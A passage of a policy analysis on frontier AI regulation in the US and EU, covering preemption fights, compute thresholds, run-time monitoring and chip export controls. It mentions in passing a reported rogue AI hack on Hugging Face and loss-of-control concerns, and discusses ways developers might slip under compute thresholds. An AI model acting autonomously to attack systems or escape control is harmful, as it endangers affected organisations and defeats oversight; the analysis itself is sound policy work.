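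These counts probably understate the effort that went into frontier laws. A deepfake law may only add a paragraph to a criminal code, whereas California's frontier law passed on the second attempt, after a veto. MultiState found only 28 laws in 2025 that placed duties on private companies, and two frontier laws are a more significant number relative to 28 than to 144. But even if each frontier law had taken ten times as much work as an ordinary AI law, legislators would still have spent most of their effort on other subjects.

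California passed the first frontier law, SB 53, so it is the best place to look for evidence that such laws displace other protections. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), California laws on companion chatbots and on AI products that pose as licensed health professionals took effect the same day. Another law that took effect that day stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused a harm autonomously, which could help both a patient hurt by a medical chatbot and a company hacked by a rogue AI agent.

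The legislature kept up this pace in 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes bills on employers, advertisers, health care providers, chatbot companies and independent audits. One of them, SB 947, prohibits employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system's output. No other state has this prohibition. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the result and, if the worker asks, describe the data used. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. A federation of unions sponsored it, and the business group CalChamber led the opposition.

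Other states may not be able to do what California did. Its legislature sits for most of the year and has a large staff, so it can pass more laws of every kind. A small legislature that meets for a few weeks might have to choose between frontier laws and other protections. But a single bill can cover both. Utah's HB 286, proposed in 2026, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots, a child protection plan.

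### Preemption without frontier rules

Federal preemption can override even a popular and well-enforced state law. States can add stricter rules if the federal law sets a "floor," but not if it sets a "ceiling."

The campaign to preempt state AI laws began in 2025 as a proposal by Republicans in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on those laws, not as a frontier safety measure. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that a version of the moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They later looked to a package of children's online safety bills, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to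 Enact Federal Preemption* reports.

Supporters of preemption have therefore been willing to attach it to almost anything. Their best argument is that a company operating in 50 states may face 50 definitions and some contradictory demands. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, gives the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do so. He thinks such conflicts are hardest on small businesses, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). This is a reasonable argument for harmonising rules on websites, but it has less force for frontier laws because their heaviest duties apply only to very large companies.

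CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That revenue estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much preemption would speed up adoption.

### The Great American AI Act

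Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

Its requirements for frontier developers went further than SB 53's. As in California, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They would also have had to hire licensed auditors every six months to judge both whether they had kept their promises and whether their precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would have licensed the auditors.

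In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing what to train a model for, training it, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. States could have kept generally applicable laws, such as civil rights law, and laws about how people offer or use AI.

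Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws regulate both models and their uses, for example by requiring a developer to assess the risks of a hiring tool before an employer buys it. Such laws do not fit neatly into a division that leaves models to the federal government and uses to the states.

Lawyers and politicians disagreed about which state laws the bill would displace. According to Tech Times, Trahan's office said it would displace a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content, and would "federalize" the state frontier laws. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought those frontier laws were at risk but that laws on companion chatbots would survive. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that even the frontier laws would survive,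 which is hard to reconcile with the bill's text.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expected many more state laws to be preempted. No earlier preemption law used the words "specifically regulating", so it was uncertain how courts would read them. But in similar cases courts have looked at a state law's practical effect, regardless of its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing.

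A law that prohibits chatbots from discussing certain subjects with children, for example, regulates the company that offers the chatbot, at least on paper. But if the company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law really regulates development. For this reason, Bullock was unsure whether state chatbot laws like Idaho's would survive. He was almost certain that the draft would override Colorado's new law on automated decisions, some of California's privacy rules on the same subject, and a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

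If he was right, the draft is the best evidence for the critics' charge, because it would have weakened protections against biased decisions and harm to children in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk. The draft had no child safety provisions of its own. It did offer workers some protection, by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and to say what share of the job losses was due to AI.

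### Why a supporter of frontier rules opposed it

Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy", thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. He particularly liked that it included the power to write detailed regulations. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and there are few requirements for the quality of an audit, so he expected auditors to compete by being lenient. Under the draft, CAISI could have set minimum standards and revoked licences. He also complained that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan so general that it reveals little, and that California has no realistic way to make it write a better one.

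He still judged the draft "net-negative as written", mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects states to build stronger laws on SB 53 and its successors as the dangers become harder to deny. Since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, a freeze might leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026. He would have accepted a narrower bargain in which federal frontier rules replaced only state frontier rules.

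The argument depends on states going further. In mid-2026 there was little evidence that they would, since only Illinois was about to enact a new frontier law that year. The November midterm elections made his prediction more plausible. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and Democratic states have led on frontier law so far.

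Many others opposed the draft. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it disastrous. The Democrats' own House commission on AI rejected it within hours. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

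### How the bargain shrank

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists three subjects on which states could no longer place new duties on AI developers: disclosure of catastrophic risks from frontier models, outside audits of those models, and incident reporting. The bill explicitly preserved state laws on AI use, state laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. It targeted the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

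This was close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had wanted, and he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, supported the bill. If courts read the word "developer" broadly, it might include a hospital that adapts a model for its own patients, though the bill's limit to catastrophic risk would probably protect most health care rules anyway.

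Trahan's summary of the shorter bill has no section on layoff notices, AI fraud or whistleblowers, all of which the June draft covered. People who wanted to protect state law on hiring got most of what they asked for, but the bill lost its federal help for workers. Congress could still pass those provisions separately, though they may attract less attention without the frontier rules beside them.

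Trahan changed the bill again on 19 November. In July she had praised "a single, clear national standard" in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Her new version would instead override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three main frontier bills in Congress now overrides stronger state laws.

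A floor will create its own disputes over which laws are stricter. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so New York's deadline is plainly stricter. A state law that covers fewer companies but demands tougher audits would be harder to rank. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide, and the answer may well be the courts.

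The bill may still change. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but they need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on much the same three subjects as the July version, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A compromise could bring the ceiling back, which would weaken state frontier laws the most.

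### Europe delays one set of rules

The European Union seems at first to fit the critics' account better. Under the AI Act, duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to begin a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes that would postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The proposal did not change the starting date for general-purpose models. In 2026 the European Parliament and national governments agreed on a delay.

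So job applicants have to wait for the high-risk rules to protect them, while the rules for the largest models apply. The Commission said the delay was needed because companies didn't yet have the technical standards to comply with the high-risk rules and some countries had been slow to appoint regulators. Developers of general-purpose models already had guidance in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

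Independent experts wrote the code with help from the Commission's AI Office, while two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were responsible for the high-risk standards. The standards were also a much bigger job, since they have to work for thousands of companies in many fields. These differences may explain why the code was finished first, though it's also possible that Brussels cared more about frontier models.

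In July 2025, executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. They did not offer to accept one set of rules in exchange for a delay to the other. Only the high-risk rules were delayed. The rules for general-purpose models covered few companies and had already begun to apply, which made them harder to postpone.

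### Money and staff

A trade-off between frontier oversight and other protections might appear in budgets even if it doesn't appear in statutes. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act contains no such sum. By comparison, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which sued iTutorGroup over its age filter, had a budget of $455 million and roughly 2,000 staff in 2024.

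That comparison makes sector regulation of AI look better funded than it is, because the commission's budget covers every kind of discrimination at work, while all of CAISI's $100 million would have gone to AI. Nobody publishes how much of the commission's budget goes to AI.

The British figures are slightly more comparable. In 2023 the government gave an initial £100 million to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators develop skills and tools to deal with AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the discrimination law that ministers rely on for hiring and credit, has had about £17 million a year for all its work.

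The tenfold difference in new money supports the complaint that the British government put frontier models first, but it doesn't show that the money came from other regulators. The equality commission's budget had been about the same since well before ChatGPT, so the AI Security Institute can't have caused its lack of money. Testing frontier models is also expensive, because the testers need a lot of computing power and compete with AI companies for staff. Still, if the government could find £100 million for the institute, it could presumably have found more than £10 million for other regulators.

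### Who weakened the discrimination laws

State legislators passed more laws on chatbots and health insurers in 2026, but Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, which cover hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions together. Many critics of frontier regulation wanted these rules most.

States began retreating from broad AI discrimination laws before any state had enacted a frontier law. Texas legislators considered a broad bill in early 2025 but passed a much narrower one. The Future of Privacy Forum found that no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's that year, and that legislators increasingly preferred disclosure to mandatory impact assessments. Frontier legislation also shifted toward disclosure, from the safety duties in SB 1047 to the published plans in SB 53. If frontier bills had been drawing support away from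 discrimination bills, they would probably have become stronger as discrimination bills weakened. Both became weaker, which suggests that the same resistance to regulation affected both.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's original law in 2024 despite worrying about its effect on innovation. xAI, a frontier developer, and the US Justice Department both sued over the law, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. Neither the opposition nor the replacement depended on a frontier law.

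The Trump administration opposed both kinds of state law. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". Two months later, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, the bill that combined frontier safety with child protection. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a primary by more than two to one, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

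Federal pressure may also explain which kinds of laws states passed. The December order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects it said Congress should leave to the states, and states passed many laws on both in 2026. Brennen thinks these subjects would have been popular anyway. He also found that only 29 states had enacted AI laws by July, down from 39 by the same point in 2025. But allowing for the laws California was expected to pass, states with more broadband money at stake did not clearly hold back more than others, so the threat of losing that money can't fully explain the drop.

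Since Mythos, the administration has eased its opposition to allow for government testing of frontier models on national security grounds, but it has shown no similar change on hiring or credit. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the framework for federal legislation that the administration published in March 2026. In it, the administration opposed a new AI regulator and asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". It proposed to rely instead on existing sector regulators, which protects people only if those regulators use their powers.

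The evidence so far suggests that discrimination laws weakened mainly because of opponents of regulation, and that frontier laws played little part. The June draft nearly became an exception. Preemption by itself had won a single vote in the Senate, but adding frontier duties gave it Democratic sponsors for the first time, so critics were right to see a danger in the draft. However, several of the draft's opponents were very concerned about catastrophic risk, and their objections helped produce a bill that leaves sector laws intact.

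## How well compute controls pick out dangerous models

A frontier law is of little use if it applies to the wrong models, even if it leaves every other protection intact. Legislators have to specify which models it covers before anyone knows which are dangerous, and most have relied on training compute. The United States also controls compute by restricting exports of AI chips, but this is meant to limit who can build models rather than to identify dangerous ones.

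### Why regulators count training compute

Training a large model takes a great deal of compute, and a developer can estimate the amount before starting. More compute has usually produced a more capable model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without a written exemption. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that compute is objective and that outsiders can verify it after training.

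Other measures lack some of these advantages. A test of hacking skill is a better guide to danger, but no one can run it until the model has been built. The number of users is known only after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This is closer to what most people mean by "frontier", and it keeps up with the field automatically, but a company can't be sure at the start of a training run whether the model will qualify.

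Large training runs are also hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Researchers have also built software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That weakens Koonin's objection that training looks the same from outside as weather forecasting, though nobody has systematically tested the software on a developer trying to disguise its work.

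Regulators have not yet used such checks. Ansari finds that governments rely on the compute figures developers report. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this probably matters little, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This seems right for a well-known American company, but it is less reassuring for a developer whose government would willingly help hide the model.

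### Estimating a model's compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

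Two of Meta's Llama models fall on opposite sides of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still below the threshold of 10^26 that US states use. Meta would have had to train the larger model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

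Many companies don't publish how much compute they used to train their models, so the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it from the models' test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator can demand the real figures, but journalists and researchers checking whether a company is complying usually can't.

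### Where the lines are

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
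| Illinois SB 315 | over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives the start date for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the one for Illinois. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York's law applies only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions materially identical. A cost test would matter more each year because compute keeps getting cheaper, so a model above 10^26 operations could eventually cost less than $100 million to train.

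The United States has no federal compute threshold. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 2026 order that set up voluntary reviews gives no figure and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

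The revenue test creates another gap, because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would have only the lighter duties, however dangerous its model was. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents, which widened this gap. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would narrow it because, according to Baker Botts, the framework would apply to any developer of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

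### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. Its list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number must be higher now. Some of the 33 were far behind the frontier by then, including GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Far fewer models had passed 10^26. Epoch AI's list gives an estimate above that threshold for only two, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. In the summer of 2026, lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful exceeded the threshold, which is closer to the bottom of the 2027 range. But companies disclose less than they used to, so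 some models may be above the threshold without outsiders knowing.

The US threshold may have missed a flagship model. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining, the long first stage of training, than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both are right, GPT-5's pretraining fell short of the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 would then cover GPT-5 only if later stages of training, which the state laws also count, brought the total above the threshold.

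The lower threshold has the opposite problem. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses 10^25, and the investor David Sacks complained in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Epoch AI's list partly supports Sacks, since training a model at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars, which many companies can now afford. But if the bill keeps the revenue and spending tests from Anthropic's framework, most start-ups would remain exempt however much compute they used.

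### How a dangerous model can stay below the line

Training compute measures what went into a model, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute developers need to build an equally capable one. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year (a hypothetical rate), an ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 FLOP to reproduce within three and a half years.

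Ansari reports that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold in about 20 months.

These trends give legislators reason to raise or lower the compute threshold, depending on which models they want to cover. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, note that people use "frontier model" to mean either a model at the cutting edge or one above a certain level of risk. A legislator who wants to cover only the cutting edge should keep raising the threshold, and some researchers have recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. But the threshold should keep falling if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, and it would eventually cover hundreds of developers. SB 53 targets the cutting edge, though the legislature finds, in the text in AGORA's *California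 SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future.

Distillation is a quicker way to stay under the compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. A company that makes both models is already covered because of the large one, but a rival that collects the answers through a paid account may not be. Amodei asks for stricter measures against distillation in a proposal of 30 November 2026, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

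Developers can also build on an existing model by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose), reusing parts of it or enlarging it. The Illinois law partly deals with this by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing one long run into several short ones. Toner and Fist had worried about this tactic, which is similar to bank customers splitting a large payment to stay below the $10,000 at which US banks must report it. But the combined total can still fall below the threshold. Someone who started from the smaller Llama model could add almost 15 times its original training compute and still be below 10^26.

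### Compute spent when the model runs

The most difficult gap in compute controls is the compute a model uses after training. A model often does better if it reasons at length before answering, or if it tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 with these methods. None of the training thresholds the paper reviews count this extra compute.

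Letting a model reason for longer takes little compute compared with training it. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning. Its owner could let it write a thousand times as much about one hard problem and still use only about 0.002% of the compute that went into training it. Repeated attempts help most where it is easy to tell whether one has worked, as in hacking, where an agent either gets into the computer or doesn't.

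The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues, in Ansari's summary, that thresholds are short-sighted because the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and danger also depends on how people use a model after training. In her view, more compute doesn't always mean more risk. For example, an Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

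Hooker's argument damages the case for treating compute as a measure of danger, but a compute threshold can still be useful even if the two are only loosely related. A minimum driving age, for example, keeps out most people who aren't ready to drive, even though age is a poor measure of how well a person drives.

### The defence of a rough filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and propose a more limited role for them. Pistillo and colleagues want a compute threshold that can be updated and that triggers closer scrutiny, but doesn't settle how a regulator treats a model. One of them, Lennart Heim, had made a similar case with Leonie Koessler in 2024. They argued that compute was the best available first filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve attention, but that regulators should base any restrictions on the results of testing those models.

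Under the approach described in Transformer's article, a government would set a compute threshold just above the level of today's best models and require developers to test any model above it for dangerous skills, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If developers found nothing dangerous at that scale, the government would raise the threshold. Only models that failed the tests would face restrictions.

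The article's best argument is that without a compute threshold as a first filter, a government would have to require expensive tests for every new model, including thousands that obviously aren't dangerous. Many start-ups couldn't afford those tests, though the largest companies could. So people who oppose thresholds to protect small firms may end up with rules that burden those firms more.

This defence works for finding a dangerous ability when it first appears, which will probably be in one of the largest models. It doesn't help with the same ability two years later in a model a tenth of the size, a question the article explicitly leaves aside. It also depends on crossing the compute threshold having light consequences. A regulator can tolerate many false alarms if developers only have to fill in a form and run some tests, but each false alarm is much more burdensome if they have to wait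 for permission to release a model.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest another use for compute that doesn't require a fixed threshold. When someone sues over damage caused by a model, a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen the danger.

A compute threshold can also cover the right company while the rest of the law fails to cover what the company's models do. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The attack probably fell short on harm rather than compute, because developers have to report a loss of control only if it injures someone. The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should have signed his stronger bill, SB 1047.

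### Rules for running models

If compute spent at run time matters more, regulators could watch that too. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what a running model does, and finds that 15 already have a commercial basis at major providers. For example, cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do.

The result is less encouraging than it sounds. These methods work when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. Ansari judged none of them adequate against a government that runs a model itself. They also matter much less once someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. And monitoring every request invades users' privacy in a way that counting a company's chips does not. (The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of the 20 and agreed on five, and the two disagreements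 were small.)

California may try a more targeted control. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes recommendations from Governor Newsom's administration that would let the state cap how much computing power a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research. The recommendations are not yet law. The cap would apply to the activity that most worries people who fear loss of control, whether the model is above or below 10^26. It would be harder to enforce than a training threshold, though, because a regulator would have to know what a company's chips were working on as well as how many it had. For example, an AI agent fixing a bug in the company's software might be doing AI research or improving the billing system.

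### Harms that no compute line would catch

Suppose an employer scores job applicants on 100 factors, using a formula fitted in 100 passes over a million past applications. By the same estimate as before, fitting the formula takes about 6 × 100 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^10 FLOP, less than a million-billionth of California's threshold. An ordinary laptop could do it in seconds. A threshold low enough to cover this tool would also cover a large share of the spreadsheets in the country.

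Image generators take more compute to train, but still far too little to reach the thresholds. Epoch AI reports that Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator, took less than 10^23 FLOP, which is under a hundredth of the EU threshold and under a thousandth of the American one. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had found no image model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although people were already using such models to make sexual deepfakes.

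Defenders of compute thresholds concede that thresholds do not address every AI harm. Transformer's article says they are poorly suited to dealing with racial bias or sexual images made without consent. Toner and Fist say that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, and that policymakers who looked only at the frontier would neglect them.

Small models are a more awkward problem for people who fear catastrophe. Toner and Fist note that a specialized model, such as an advanced successor to the protein-folding program AlphaFold, could pose serious risks. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Legislators could set a separate, lower threshold for such models, as Biden's order did with 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the state laws has an equivalent.

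### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. The main aim is to stop a rival from building the most capable AI, particularly for military use. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who calls the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for such chips.

According to InfoCom, Amodei also argues for stricter controls on safety grounds, because preserving the American lead over China would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. He wants the government to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. President Trump has argued for lighter rules on American developers because he thinks strict ones could let China catch up.

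The controls rely on officials being able to track a chip after its sale, notice if someone moves it through a third country, and stop the buyer from renting similar chips elsewhere. Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

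The government had also been loosening the controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

In November the government tightened the rules again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) adds that existing data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because officials think chips are more likely to be diverted from there. (The June order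 that restricted two of Anthropic's models also used export controls, but it limited access to models and not to chips.)

The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. On those assumptions, 750 chips would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips, if they were about as fast, could reach 10^26 in less than three weeks.

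So the rule should make it hard to train a very large model in a single rented data centre. It does much less to stop a company from running a finished model, since 750 chips can run many copies. A company could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each. This would work poorly for training, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but well enough for running thousands of separate agents.

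Smuggling and renting also make it hard to measure how far behind China is in compute. Sales figures leave out smuggled chips, and a company in Beijing may be renting chips in Malaysia. A count of chips inside China would therefore make the gap look wider than it is.

### What a lead of some months is worth

The gap between the models themselves is easier to observe. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants stricter export controls, so he has an interest in the subject, though a narrow lead could equally suggest that existing controls haven't achieved much.

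His figure is for Chinese models in general, but it is also a rough guide to open-weight models, since many of the strongest are Chinese. Narayanan and Kapoor put open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones. Peter Haigh's forecast for hacking suggests a wider range. If open-weight models match OpenAI's prototype at some point in 2027, that will be about six to 17 months after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

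Supporters of frontier rules see this lag as roughly how long a duty on a few American companies can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation. Safety measures that slow those companies down shorten it. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If that delayed every new model by the full period, each wait would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead, depending on which figures are right. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks would use up less, but Amodei still calls it "very substantial".

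When the most advanced developer is months ahead, its lead helps more against loss of control than against misuse. If it learns to confine its agents during that time and publishes the method, everyone who catches up later can use it. A criminal who gets an open-weight model that is good at hacking has no interest in confining it, so the lead only delays the misuse.

People who favour resilience can use the delay, but only if defenders know what is coming and can act in time. A software company that gets early access to a new model might fix the worst flaws in its software in three months. A hospital that needs two years to replace its computer system will still be vulnerable when the open-weight version arrives. Money and staff to speed up the replacement would probably help the hospital more than another three months of American lead.

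The lag is of very little use to people who want to deal with present harms first, because the models that make sexual deepfakes are already open to anyone and hiring software was never at the frontier. It might help with a new kind of abuse that at first is possible only with the best models. Legislators would have some months to ban it while a few companies could still switch it off, but few legislatures pass laws that quickly.

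## Licensing in design and in practice

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, so developers do not need official approval to train or release one. But in June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and by October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system.

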